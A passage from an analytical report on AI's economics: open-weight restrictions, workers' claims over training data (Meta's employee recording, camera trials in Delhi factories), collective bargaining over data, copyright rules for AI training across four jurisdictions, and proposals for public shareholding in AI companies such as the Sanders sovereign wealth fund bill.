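The Stimson Center replies that restriction gains only a little time and concentrates power in a few companies and government agencies while it lasts. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, also expects one company's restraint to hold only until open models catch up. Both are probably right about the timing, since open models trail by about half a year in cybersecurity. June's shutdown also supports Stimson's point about power. Businesses that had built their work on Fable 5 lost access to it overnight because of a dispute they had no part in, while anyone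 using downloaded weights was unaffected.

Whether a half-year head start is worth the concentration of power depends on what defenders can do with it. In software they can do a lot, as the 10,000 flaws show, if companies fix the flaws and users install the updates. A head start is worth less against a biological weapon, because nobody can patch the human body in a few months. This is a reason to judge each release by the particular danger it poses. Even Anthropic, which keeps its own weights secret, has joined Nvidia in opposing a blanket ban on open weights, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Mistral tried a middle course by giving security experts and governments about three weeks to test Large 4 before it published the weights, though three weeks is short compared with a half-year lag.

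Governments also compete over whose model weights the world uses. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan favored open models, and the EU's AI Act spares developers of openly licensed models some paperwork unless the models pose systemic risks. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a June letter in a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, argues that the restrictions on Fable and Mythos are pushing companies and countries toward AI that nobody else can cut off. The Stimson Center expects many of them to turn to Chinese models. An American ban on releasing weights would mainly remove the American alternatives, because the Chinese models would still be available for download.

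## Training data: commons, licenses and workers' claims

Most companies that publish a model's weights don't publish its training data. People who want AI to be a commons would open that data to everyone, since one developer's use of it doesn't leave less for others. But those who want AI to strengthen workers often want workers to have the right to withhold the records that capture their skill, or at least to charge for them.

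The same worker can have an interest in both sharing training data and restricting its use. A nurse benefits when hospitals pool their records, because the AI assistant on the ward gets better. But if the records also show how experienced nurses decide which patients need a doctor at once, pooling them helps hospitals do without that experience.

### What employers record

Acemoglu and colleagues use the term "expertise theft" for two practices. One is copying published work, such as articles, pictures and music, without paying its creators, and selling a system that imitates it. The other is training AI on a company's own employees as they do their jobs. Few people would willingly train their own replacement, but employees do something similar when their employer uses their work to build a system that can do the same work. Acemoglu and colleagues compare the situation to the Napster years,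 when music piracy spread faster than the law could respond and musicians bore the cost. They don't regard all AI training as theft. They want laws that give workers ownership of their capabilities and creative output, but they leave the details open.

Employers have plenty of data they could use to copy what their workers do. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) cites a 2024 OECD survey in which three-quarters of US firms said they collected data on their workers through monitoring tools. Nine in ten of those firms said workers couldn't opt out.

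In April 2026 Meta told employees that it would record how they use their computers. The software captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots from staff in the United States, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Meta explained that AI models were good at research and coding but still struggled with things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. At first, staff couldn't opt out. More than 1,800 signed a petition against the program, and some feared that the data would help build their replacements, as Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports. Meta then let people pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. It suspended the program on June 22 (The Next Web, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*, 2026), after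 an engineer found that people across the company could read the data, including private conversations. Meta hasn't said whether it trained any model on the recordings.

Garment workers near Delhi had less information and less leverage. In late March and early April 2026, two factories had staff wear head-mounted cameras from Egolab, a start-up that collects footage for training robots. In return, Egolab offered factory owners free reports on how workers spent their time. One sample report classed 51 percent of idle time as socializing. *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (The India Forum, 2026), which draws on interviews with 20 of the workers, reports that managers told some of them the cameras would bring in more orders and others that the footage was for "training". A few tailors opened the cameras, watched the clips on their phones and worked out that the purpose was AI. Each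 worker received a carton of mango drink as compensation. Many took the cameras off, some repeatedly, which ruined the footage, and the trial ended after two weeks. Most of the consent rules in India's data protection law don't take effect until mid-2027.

Collectors also ask people to hand over finished work. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* describes requests for documents, spreadsheets and code from contractors' past or current jobs, each paired with the instruction that led to it. OpenAI gave the contractors a tool to remove confidential material. Even so, a contractor could be selling a file that an earlier employer owns.

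"Theft" is a loaded word for some of this, since the employer paid for the hours and the worker keeps the skill. But the skill becomes less scarce, because the employer can now get it from a machine. The law professor De Stefano, in *Training your replacement one keystroke at a time*, prefers to call it hidden wage theft, since Meta's staff would have trained its systems just by doing their normal work. On that view, the employer owes them more pay for a second product, the training data.

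Stopping the use of such records would also hurt some workers. The customer-support assistant, for example, learned from the company's best agents and helped novices most. If those agents could have vetoed the use of their records, they might have protected their own position at the newcomers' expense. There is therefore a stronger case for consulting and paying them than for giving each person a veto.

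### What workers do when they find out

Workers can also respond by keeping what they know to themselves. In early 2025 Cullen and colleagues showed 1,039 employed Americans a short video about AI at work. The version some of them saw explained that companies can train AI on recordings of employees. Those people were more likely to say they would refuse to document their work, demonstrate it on camera or accept more monitoring, and an index of such answers rose by 35 percent. They also seemed more willing to slow down or avoid monitored channels, but that difference could have been due to chance.

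A later version of the experiment, summarized in Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, put real money at stake. The 971 participants earned income from online surveys, work that AI can increasingly imitate. The economists offered them $10 to let developers use their past answers. Among people who had seen the video about training data, 41 percent refused, compared with 25 percent of the others. This is decent evidence that people will give up money to protect a skill, but the only skill tested was answering surveys, and a salaried employee who refuses a manager risks much more than $10.

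Much of the knowledge companies want is still in people's heads. More than 80 percent of the participants in the first experiment said they knew things about dealing with clients or managing projects that their employer's documents didn't contain. They may overestimate what they know, and 72 percent were managers, so they weren't typical. But if the claim is even roughly right, a company that alarms its staff may end up with worse AI.

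### Data as labor

The idea that people should earn money from their data was first applied to consumers. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) observed that technology companies treat data as capital that they find and own, although users' activity creates it. Tagging a friend in a photograph or reviewing a barbershop helps train software. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues argue that treating this activity as work would give people a reason to supply better data and a share of the income from AI.

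Two of the economists' reasons for expecting low pay also apply to employees. First, only a few companies buy such data, so each can keep the price down by buying less than it otherwise would. Second, each user deals with those companies alone. In *Should we treat data as labor?*, their summary of the paper, Lanier and Weyl therefore propose "data labor unions" that could call a strike and certify the quality of members' data. They also raise the possibility of a minimum wage for data.

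Most individuals would get very little. Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year for its users' posts. If Reddit passed all of it on to 100 million people, each would get 60 cents a year. Someone who supplies data in large amounts can earn more, but the price depends heavily on who is selling. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) reports that licenses for existing video cost AI developers $1 to $4 a minute, or $60 to $240 an hour. Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026) reports that an Indian housewife who films herself slicing mangoes for robot developers gets just over $2 an hour. The prices aren't strictly comparable, because the footage differs in quality and the license fee goes to whoever owns the video. The housewife earns more than the Delhi tailors did for sewing, and she can decline the work, whereas the tailors' employer had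 already agreed on their behalf when they got the mango drink.

### One seller and ten sellers

Suppose ten people do the same job at one company. Each produces goods worth $100 a day and splits that evenly with the company, so pay is $50. For simplicity, assume they could earn nothing elsewhere. The company wants to train an AI on records of their work. At full quality, the AI would raise a worker's output to $120 a day, or produce $60 a day in a job with no worker. One person's records would take the AI halfway to full quality, and each further person's would close half of the remaining gap. Nine people's records would therefore take it to 99.8 percent, and all ten to 99.9 percent.

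If the company owns the records, it trains the AI before bargaining over pay. Losing a worker then costs the company $60 a day ($120 minus $60), and the worker gets half of that, or $30.

If ten workers each own their own records, one who refuses to sell lowers the AI's quality by a tenth of a percentage point. Threatening to refuse is worth about 12 cents a day in extra pay. The worker may as well sell, because the company can use the other nine sets of records to drive pay down anyway. All ten workers reason the same way, so they all sell, and the company can then cut everyone's pay.

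If the ten workers own the records jointly and bargain over the records and their pay at the same time, the company will have neither an AI nor any staff if they refuse. They can then claim half of the full $120.

| Per worker, per day | Pay | Company's share |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | $50 | $50 |
| Company owns the records | $30 | $90 |
| Each worker owns their own | $30 | $90 |
| Workers own them together | $60 | $60 |

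The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the main result of *Labor as Capital*. Cullen and colleagues prove that when workers' records can substitute for one another, the separate sellers' contributions add up to less than the records are worth together. If any one person's records would do, individual owners get nothing from the AI's gains. Yet individual ownership was the most popular remedy in their survey, with 70 percent in favor.

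The second row may not last, because workers who expect their pay to drop to $30 have a reason to hide what they know. If they do, output falls now and the AI is worse later. Under some conditions even the company loses, and it would do better to promise not to train on its employees' work. A ban on such training would restore the first row but give up the extra $20 a day.

The result in the last row holds only if the company can't get the records elsewhere. If ten people at a supplier abroad do the same job and will sell their records, the group's pay falls back to about $30. This is a serious problem for the Delhi tailors, since people sew shirts in dozens of countries. DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) reports that thousands of Indian factory workers already wear such cameras. A group has more bargaining power if its knowledge is specific to one company's customers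 or machines.

An AI model keeps what it has learned from workers' records, so withholding records later does not halt its work the way an ordinary strike stops production. A union that sells its members' records once for a lump sum therefore has little to bargain with the following year. It would do better to license them for a limited period or take a share of the continuing savings. Members may also disagree over how to divide the money, because AI firms often ask for recordings of a company's top performers, who could fairly say that equal shares undervalue them. The theoretical model leaves out such disputes.

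The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, negotiated rules requiring consent and payment for digital replicas of its members. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) notes that a Spanish law requires companies to tell worker representatives about the rules in algorithms that affect working conditions. A right to information is much weaker than ownership, but workers can't negotiate over what their employer records if they don't know what it is. EU law also recognizes data cooperatives, which can negotiate over the use of their members' data.

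Freelance writers face another obstacle, because competition authorities may treat an agreement on the price of their work as a cartel. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) asks governments to declare such joint bargaining legal. It argues that competition pushes the price of a good toward the cost of producing one more unit, which for information is close to zero, so people who produce information need some protection from competition to earn anything. The usual protections have been copyright, secrecy, public funding and monopoly. Vincent, Prewitt and Li expect AI to weaken copyright, since it can extract the unprotected facts and ideas from a protected text, and they fear that only very large companies will then find it worthwhile to produce information.

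### Copyright in four places

Copyright is the main legal tool for making AI developers pay for training data. It covers the particular words or images someone produced, but not facts, methods or styles. Countries apply it to AI training quite differently.

| | Who may train on what | Who gets paid | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Anyone, on works they can lawfully access, unless the owner has opted out | Owners who opt out and then sell a license | The owner |
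| United States | Depends on whether the copying is "fair use" | Owners who win or settle a lawsuit, or sign a deal | Judges, case by case |
| India (proposed) | Any developer, on any work it can lawfully access | Owners, from a share of developers' revenue | A committee appointed by the government sets the rate, and owners can't refuse |
| United Kingdom | Researchers, for noncommercial purposes; others need permission | Owners who sell a license | The owner, until Parliament changes the law |

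The EU's rules come from a 2019 directive on "text and data mining," or computer analysis of large collections. Universities, museums and similar bodies may copy works for scientific research even if the owner objects. Everyone else must respect an owner's opt-out, which has to be machine-readable for online material. Owners who don't opt out aren't paid. The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models released since August 2025 to publish a summary of the training data. The summary must name the main data collections and the web domains that supplied the most material. It helps owners find out whether a developer may have used their work, but it doesn't list individual works.

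American copyright law has no special rule for AI, so judges ask, among other things, whether a copy serves a new purpose and whether it harms the market for the original. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (February 2025), a judge ruled against a start-up that had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's summaries of legal points. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought and scanned, but could not keep a library of pirated ones. Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the writers suing it had offered too little evidence that its models hurt sales of their books. He added that training without permission would often be illegal, since large numbers of machine-written books could ruin the market for human ones. None of these rulings binds other courts.

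Chhabria's reasoning comes closest to covering the harm that Acemoglu and colleagues describe, because it counts competition from AI output even if that output copies no sentence. But it concerns book sales, so a court could accept it and still offer no remedy to a translator whose clients now use AI.

In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case over pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books, before legal fees. The deal covers past copying and grants no license for future training. For comparison, HarperCollins licensed books to a developer for $5,000 a title and gave authors half.

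India's proposal, published by a government committee in December 2025, goes further than any of these in guaranteeing payment. Developers would automatically receive a license to train on everything they can lawfully access, and would owe a percentage of revenue once the model earned money. A single nonprofit body would collect and distribute the royalties. This would spare developers millions of negotiations and copyright owners the burden of lawsuits. However, owners could not refuse to have their work used for training, and an official committee would set the royalty rate.

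In December 2024, the British government proposed an opt-out system like the EU's as its preferred option. Musicians and writers objected strongly, and in March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option. Meanwhile, developers can train their models abroad. The High Court in London ruled in November 2025 that Stability AI's image model was not an illegal copy, because its weights don't store the pictures it learned from.

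### Who collects the license fee

These regimes pay copyright owners, and employees seldom hold the copyright in their work. Under the American "work for hire" rule, the employer owns the copyright in whatever an employee writes on the job. Keystrokes and recordings of phone calls usually aren't creative works, and US law generally gives employees no explicit rights over them. None of the four systems in the table would have paid the Delhi tailors or the support agents.

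Of the 24 major data deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, 7 pay the people who made the material. In the other 17, the money goes only to an intermediary such as News Corp, which gets more than $250 million from OpenAI over five years. At the French newspaper Le Monde, by contrast, journalists get a quarter of the revenue because their unions were strong enough to insist on it. A license can produce money for workers, but their contract with their employer determines how much they get.

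### Open collections and who pays for them

Many developers, including public ones, depend on free collections of data. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, has copied billions of web pages and gives the copies away. In June 2025 a group of researchers led by the nonprofit EleutherAI released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. They used it to train two models with 7 billion weights each, which performed about as well as Meta's 2023 Llama models of the same size. Harvard's library released nearly a million scanned books in the same month, most of them out of copyright.

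Such collections also hold down prices, because a developer won't pay much for data that resembles something it can get for free. The two aims conflict most directly here. Vincent and colleagues advise people who produce information to keep AI companies from getting it indirectly, and a free copy of the web such as Common Crawl is the most obvious indirect route. The more producers follow this advice, the stronger their bargaining position and the smaller Common Crawl becomes.

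One option is to pay people to produce data instead of charging others to copy it. The Protein Data Bank, a free archive of the shapes of proteins, works roughly this way. Scientists measured the shapes while supported by salaries and research grants, and journals and funders generally require them to deposit the results. Google DeepMind then trained AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, on the archive. The scientists didn't need royalties because they had already been paid for the work. A government could similarly pay nurses or electricians to record difficult cases, then publish the records. But the records would help companies that want to replace nurses as much as those that want to assist them. A single payment would therefore have to cover the risk of being replaced, which is very hard to price.

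A governed commons can set conditions on how its data is used. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, asked its community to read phrases aloud and gathered more than 300 hours of labeled speech in ten days, which it used to build speech recognition for the Māori language. It keeps control of the recordings and licenses its work on the condition that Māori benefit. It turned down a company that wanted to buy such data. The volunteers had a reason to contribute that money alone might not have given them. The arrangement also works because few other recordings of the language exist, so developers can't easily get the data elsewhere.

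The EU is trying something similar with its data spaces, in which companies and public bodies in a particular field share data under common rules. Under the health version, which became law in 2025, hospitals will have to make patient records available from 2029, with names removed, for approved purposes that include training AI. Users will work in a secure system, and the law bars them from using the data to deny someone a job or insurance. Patients can opt out, but the nurses and doctors whose judgment the records contain cannot. The Data Union Strategy, which the European Commission published in November 2025, aims mainly to get enough data to developers, and it plans "data labs" to help firms and researchers find and pool data.

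### Whether payment shuts out small developers

Most public projects could not afford the prices that a large company can pay. At $5,000 a title, OpenEuroLLM's whole budget of nearly €40 million would buy fewer than 10,000 books. The project would also have to find the owners and negotiate with each of them. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas add that buyers can't judge data without examining it, which gives them a chance to copy it. Sellers therefore prefer buyers they know, or go through brokers who take a share.

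The opt-out system creates a similar divide, even though it sets no price. The developers of Apertus leave out any website that opts out, while a rich company can buy a license from its publisher. As more owners opt out, the gap between public and private models may grow. The EU's research exception helps universities, but it is unclear whether it covers a model that businesses then use commercially. The duty to publish a summary of training data also applies to open models, but it is lighter for small firms, which can name fewer web domains.

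How a government designs the payment matters more than whether it requires one. A flat license fee of $50 million is 0.25 percent of the revenue of a company that takes in $20 billion, but ten times the revenue of a start-up that takes in $5 million. A 1 percent royalty would cost the company $200 million and the start-up $50,000, and a university that gives its model away would owe nothing. India's plan to charge a share of revenue would therefore burden public and small developers much less than a system of private deals.

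Under a royalty on revenue, creators earn nothing from a free model, however many customers they lose to it. The royalty could instead fall on whoever sells access, so that a cloud company hosting Apertus would pay and the Swiss universities that developed it would not. But a firm that runs the model on its own machines to replace its translators would still pay no royalty. Its savings would appear as higher profit, which an ordinary profit tax would reach more easily than a copyright royalty.

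## Public shareholding in AI companies

Like royalties and taxes, public ownership of shares in AI companies could spread AI's profits more widely. In 2026 Senator Sanders and President Trump both suggested that the US government hold shares in AI companies, and OpenAI offered to donate some.

A government that owned half the shares of an AI company could collect half of any dividends and vote on how the company is run. That wouldn't make the product a public good, because the weights could stay secret and a subscription could cost as much as before. In the earlier pricing example, the monopolist makes a profit of 25, half of which is 12.5. Charging users only for compute would add more than 1,000 to the total gain. The government could vote for that lower price, but then there would be no profit to share.

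### What the Sanders bill requires

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Sanders introduced in the Senate on June 18, would create a government-owned investment fund. It covers any company with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centers, AI chips and computers, advanced robots, or models above a common threshold for very large training runs. Both Nvidia and OpenAI would therefore have to pay, while small developers and the universities behind Apertus would not.

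Each company would pay a tax in newly issued shares until the Treasury held 50 percent. If a company had 100 shares, it would issue another 100 to the fund, and someone who owned 10 percent of the company would then own 5 percent. The company would lose no cash. The fund would get half of every class of shares, including any with extra votes. Sanders calls the tax one-time, but whenever the company later issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to give the fund the same number.

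Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from their AI business, and the tax would apply only to the AI business. The separated businesses could not share directors, finance each other or run joint ventures. Amazon might manage to split off its data centers, but is unlikely to do so in 90 days. Separating Google's search engine from its AI would be harder because the boundary between them is less clear.

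A seven-member commission would manage the fund. The president would appoint the commissioners with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to the same party. One would represent labor, and others would need experience in fund management, AI or privacy. Commissioners could not own shares in the companies or work for them within five years of leaving.

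The commission would vote the fund's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allowed. With exactly half the votes, it could block any proposal and often pass one, because some other shareholders don't vote. Its directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could do so at the expense of the company's profits, and other shareholders could not sue them for it.

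Each year the fund could pay out 5 percent of its average market value, minus running costs, for direct payments and for services such as health care, education and housing. Congress would still have to approve the spending. No payment could require the fund to sell shares, and the fund could not bail out a failing AI company.

### Where the $1,000 would come from

Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is right, since 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million people. But those payments would leave none of the payout for health care or housing.

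The bigger problem is that the companies may not have enough cash to pay the dividends. Sanders said the money would come from companies' dividends and acknowledged that many AI firms aren't profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Since the fund would own only half of the shares, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for it to receive $350 billion. That is more than the nearly $600 billion projected for all AI-related investment in the United States this year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). If the companies instead paid dividends of 1 percent of their value, the fund would get $70 billion, or about $200 a person.

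There are several ways to make up the difference, all with drawbacks. The fund's directors could demand larger dividends, which would leave the companies less to invest and more reason to sell whatever earns the most, including systems that replace workers. Congress could add money from ordinary taxes, but then the money wouldn't come from the fund. The fund could also sell shares. Roll Call reports that the bill forbids this, but the text says only that a payment may not require a sale, so the commission might be free to sell by choice. If the fund sold 5 percent of its shares every year, its stake would fall from 50 percent to about 30 percent in ten years, and it would lose voting power as well.

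When reporters asked about companies that never make a profit, Sanders answered, "We will see what happens," as Munis (2026) reports in *Make AI work for ordinary people*. He added that the public couldn't lose money on shares it hadn't bought. That is true of the fund, but many Americans already own the same companies through pensions and retirement accounts. The Congressional Research Service notes that a group of large technology companies heavily involved in AI makes up more than 40 percent of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. Suppose a retiree has $100,000 in an S&P 500 index fund, and $20,000 of it represents AI businesses that the bill covers. The transfer would cost the retiree $10,000 at once, about as much as ten years of payments. A household with no savings would receive the payments and lose nothing, so the plan would still help the poor most, but people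 with retirement savings would pay for it along with billionaires.

### What Alaska and Norway did differently

Sanders cites Alaska and Norway as precedents. Alaska has saved surplus oil revenue in its Permanent Fund since 1976 and paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Patrick Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, values the fund at $91 billion. The Sanders bill lists payments per person of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025.

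Alaska's fund holds roughly $120,000 for each of the state's approximately 740,000 residents, while the AI fund would hold about $20,000 per American. Alaska can pay each resident around $1,000 and still have money left for the state budget. To pay the same amount per person, the AI fund would have to distribute everything it was allowed to.

Both oil funds also began with cash. A government that sells oil or taxes its sale can invest the money in whatever it likes, and Norway puts its savings into thousands of foreign companies. The AI fund would begin with shares in a few companies that, as Schena says, are "cash-hungry" and have uncertain prospects. The fund would shrink if AI disappointed investors. It might also shrink if AI succeeded but competition kept prices low, because most of the gains would then go to the companies that use AI rather than those that sell it.

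### Smaller stakes, taxes and personal accounts

OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" in April 2026. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it would invest in the leading developers and in companies that use AI, and could distribute its returns to households. Because it would also own shares in companies that use AI, it is better protected than the Sanders fund if low prices leave the developers with little profit. Fortune (2026) reports that the fund would start with donated shares, so it would cost taxpayers nothing, though the government would probably need Congress's permission to hold them. According to Moon's (2026) *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, Altman was suggesting in July that leading AI companies each give a 5 percent stake. He had told Sanders that he supported public ownership of shares but not a 50 percent stake.

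| Plan | What the public would get | Size | Money for households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Shares that companies hand over as a tax, with votes and board seats | 50% | About $1,000 a person each year, if the fund has the cash |
| Altman's suggestion | Donated shares | Reportedly 5% | About $100 a person on the same assumptions |
| Trump's remarks | Voluntary stakes | Not announced | Not announced |
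| Amodei's options | Taxes, or an investment account for everyone | Depends on the tax | Long-term income support if AI permanently reduces demand for labor |

The $100 assumes that every company in Sanders's estimate gives 5 percent and that the fund pays out 5 percent of its value. OpenAI alone, valued at $850 billion, would give shares worth $42.5 billion, enough to pay about $6 a person. Giving up the shares might still be a good deal for OpenAI. In CFR's podcast episode *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, host Sebastian Mallaby raises the possibility that Altman is trying to win over the public or the government.

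Trump told reporters in June that companies could give "pieces" of themselves to the American public, which would become a partner. Semafor, which Munis cites, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supports a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would use the shares to fund Trump Accounts, a type of investment account for children. Since January 2025, the government has made about 30 investment deals in other strategic industries, worth $27 billion in total. In the best-known deal, it converted grants to the chipmaker Intel into a 10 percent stake without board seats or votes. Schena points out that income from these holdings goes to the government with no specific purpose, so nothing directs it to people who lose work to AI.

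Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that if AI permanently lowers demand for labor, the government will probably need to provide long-term income support to many people. He suggests paying for this with taxes on "relevant companies" or higher capital gains taxes, and mentions universal capital accounts as another option. Anthropic has also proposed national wealth funds with stakes in AI.

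Taxes can do much of what shares do. A government that taxed half of everything a company paid its shareholders would collect the same money as one that owned half the shares. But a tax gives the government no votes in the company, and Congress can raise, lower or repeal it in any year. Shares are harder to take back, which would help if AI companies became powerful enough to get their taxes cut. A general tax on profits, however, would also reach companies that use AI to replace workers, and the Sanders fund would own no shares in those.

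None of these plans has come close to becoming law. In mid-August the legislation tracker BillTrack50 listed Sanders as the bill's only sponsor and showed no action since it was referred to the Senate Finance Committee on the day he introduced it. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027. As of July, the White House had published no details of its own idea, according to the Congressional Research Service. The service also says that if Congress did pass the bill, companies or their shareholders might challenge it in court. They could argue that the transfer, whatever the bill calls it, takes property without paying for it, which the Constitution forbids.

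### What the survey asked

The idea is more popular than its progress in Congress suggests. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) describes a survey of 1,690 American adults, conducted between June 18 and 29, that asked whether they supported a proposed law requiring AI companies to transfer 50 percent of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. Verasight randomly chose which respondents saw a version that named Sanders.

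Without his name, 69 percent supported the plan, including 82 percent of Democrats, 77 percent of independents and 59 percent of Republicans. With his name, overall support was 64 percent, and 48 percent among Republicans. The margin of error is 2.8 points for the whole sample, but about half the respondents saw each version, so it is around 4 points for each version and more than 5 for the difference between them. The 5-point drop in overall support could therefore be due to chance.

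The question's wording probably raised support, because it mentioned what the public would receive but not possible costs, such as smaller retirement accounts or less investment. TNW's *Most Americans now say the public should own half of the big AI companies* notes that redistribution tends to poll better in the abstract than in its specifics. The question also described a fund that the "American public" would own, but under the bill, presidential appointees would control the votes. People may want the money without wanting the government on company boards. In the same survey, only 30 percent trusted the government more than Anthropic to judge whether AI models are safe, while 14 percent trusted Anthropic more.

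### Owner and regulator at once

Michael Bloomberg, who founded the financial data company of the same name, argues in *Government-owned AI is a terrible idea* (2026) that government shareholding would do more harm than good. He writes that Americans already benefit from AI by using it, and that if AI companies pay too little tax, Congress should fix the tax code. He expects that companies with government shareholders would compete for political favor instead of customers, and that the public would pay for bailouts when they failed. Like Thierer, he fears that politics would influence what chatbots say.

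The conflict between owning companies and regulating them would take a different form under each plan. In June, the government's restrictions led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models. If the government had owned 5 percent of OpenAI and nothing of Anthropic, it would have been restricting a competitor of a company it partly owned. Sanders's bill avoids this because the fund would own half of every large AI company, but any rule that hurt the whole industry would then hurt the fund. A safety rule that lowered the companies' value by 1 percent would cost the fund $70 billion and reduce each person's payment by about $10 a year. Voters might accept that for safer AI, but members of Congress who had come to rely on the money for health care might not. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) makes a similar point about Trump's idea. A 2 percent stake in a $3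 trillion company is worth $60 billion, which gives the government a financial reason to help the company grow.

The bill's ban on bailouts covers only the fund's own money, so Congress could still rescue a company with other money. Voters who received checks from the fund might want that. The bill also limits the fund's directors to five goals, but a determined commission could use "public safety" to justify a lot of interference in what chatbots say.

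An article that PYMNTS summarizes recommends keeping the shares in a separate, passive fund with limited votes and strong barriers against political control. This would ease Bloomberg's concerns but would also give up the public's say over AI, which is half of Sanders's purpose.

Bloomberg's objection that government ownership discourages risk-taking is probably the most serious one, and the rule about new shares strengthens it. Suppose a company worth $900 billion, half of which the fund already owns, wants to raise $100 billion. New investors will want 10 percent of the resulting $1 trillion company, and the fund gets another 10 percent for free. The earlier shareholders are left with 80 percent, or $800 billion, so the private ones, who own half of that, lose $50 billion. They might prefer that the company borrow the money, since loans don't trigger the tax, but a company with large debts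 is more likely to fail.

The tax would also discourage people from backing new companies. Suppose an investor puts $10 million into each of ten start-ups and expects nine to fail and one to return $150 million, for an overall gain of $50 million. If the successful one has to hand over half of its shares when its AI sales pass $200 million, the investor gets $75 million and loses $25 million overall. The bill's rules against moving a company abroad to avoid the tax can't stop a founder from starting a new company in another country.

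Two days after Bloomberg's article, Elizabeth Wilkins and Todd Tucker (2026) replied to critics of government shareholding in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*. They think the debate should be about democracy and whether the public will get any meaningful say in how a handful of companies change work and public discussion. They criticize the Trump administration for buying stakes with little or no public debate, but note that the government's Intel stake is worth five times what it paid. They also note that public bodies own part or all of companies such as Volkswagen, Renault and British Steel, and say this ownership limits how many jobs move abroad.

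These examples show that a market economy can function with public shareholders, but they are weaker evidence that public shares would work well in AI. Intel's shares rose during a boom in chips, and one good investment doesn't show that officials can choose investments well. Volkswagen also has workers' representatives on its board, so its protection of jobs can't be credited to the government's shares alone. None of these examples involves a government owning close to half of every large company in an industry. Wilkins and Tucker's argument about democracy is harder to dismiss, because taxing the companies would not by itself give the public a vote on what they build.

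### Whether board votes could favor workers

Sanders told reporters that members of the fund's board could try to stop decisions that lead to widespread job loss. The bill makes worker welfare one of the fund's goals, but doesn't say whether that means keeping people in their current jobs, raising their pay or lowering the prices they pay. A robot that installs cable, for example, hurts some electricians but helps people who need cable. Only one of the seven commissioners would represent labor.

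Suppose the commission took worker welfare to mean extending workers' abilities, and voted to stop OpenAI from selling an agent that does a bookkeeper's whole job. An accounting firm could buy a similar agent from Anthropic or Google. To keep bookkeepers in work, the fund's directors would have to make the same decision at all three companies, but the bill prohibits votes that have the effect of coordinating competitors. The American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the bill, doubts that anyone could enforce this ban, since all the directors would have the same goals. An effective ban would prevent the most direct way of protecting bookkeepers, but without one the companies might stop competing on price and quality. Even if the directors did coordinate their votes, the accounting firm could still download a Chinese open-weight model.

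The fund's directors would be more likely to succeed by adding products than by blocking them. They could have a company offer what a public laboratory might, such as collaborative tools and the training that employers won't pay for. Customers who wanted these things would have no reason to leave. If such a program cost a company $10 billion a year in profit that it would otherwise have paid to shareholders, the fund would lose $5 billion, or about $15 per American, and private shareholders would lose the rest. The program would be less of a bargain for the public than this split suggests, because private investors would expect such costs and pay less for the company's shares. A government grant could buy the same program openly and from any developer, including a university.

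Public shares would matter more if AI took over so much work that steering could no longer protect wages. But $1,000 a year doesn't replace a salary. To pay everyone $20,000 a year by distributing 5 percent of its value annually, the fund would have to be worth about $136 trillion, nearly 20 times Sanders's estimate. AI companies might become that valuable if their systems did most of the economy's work. In Restrepo's model of such an economy, nearly all income goes to whoever owns the computers. The bill would give the public a half stake in the companies that make the chips and run the large data centers.
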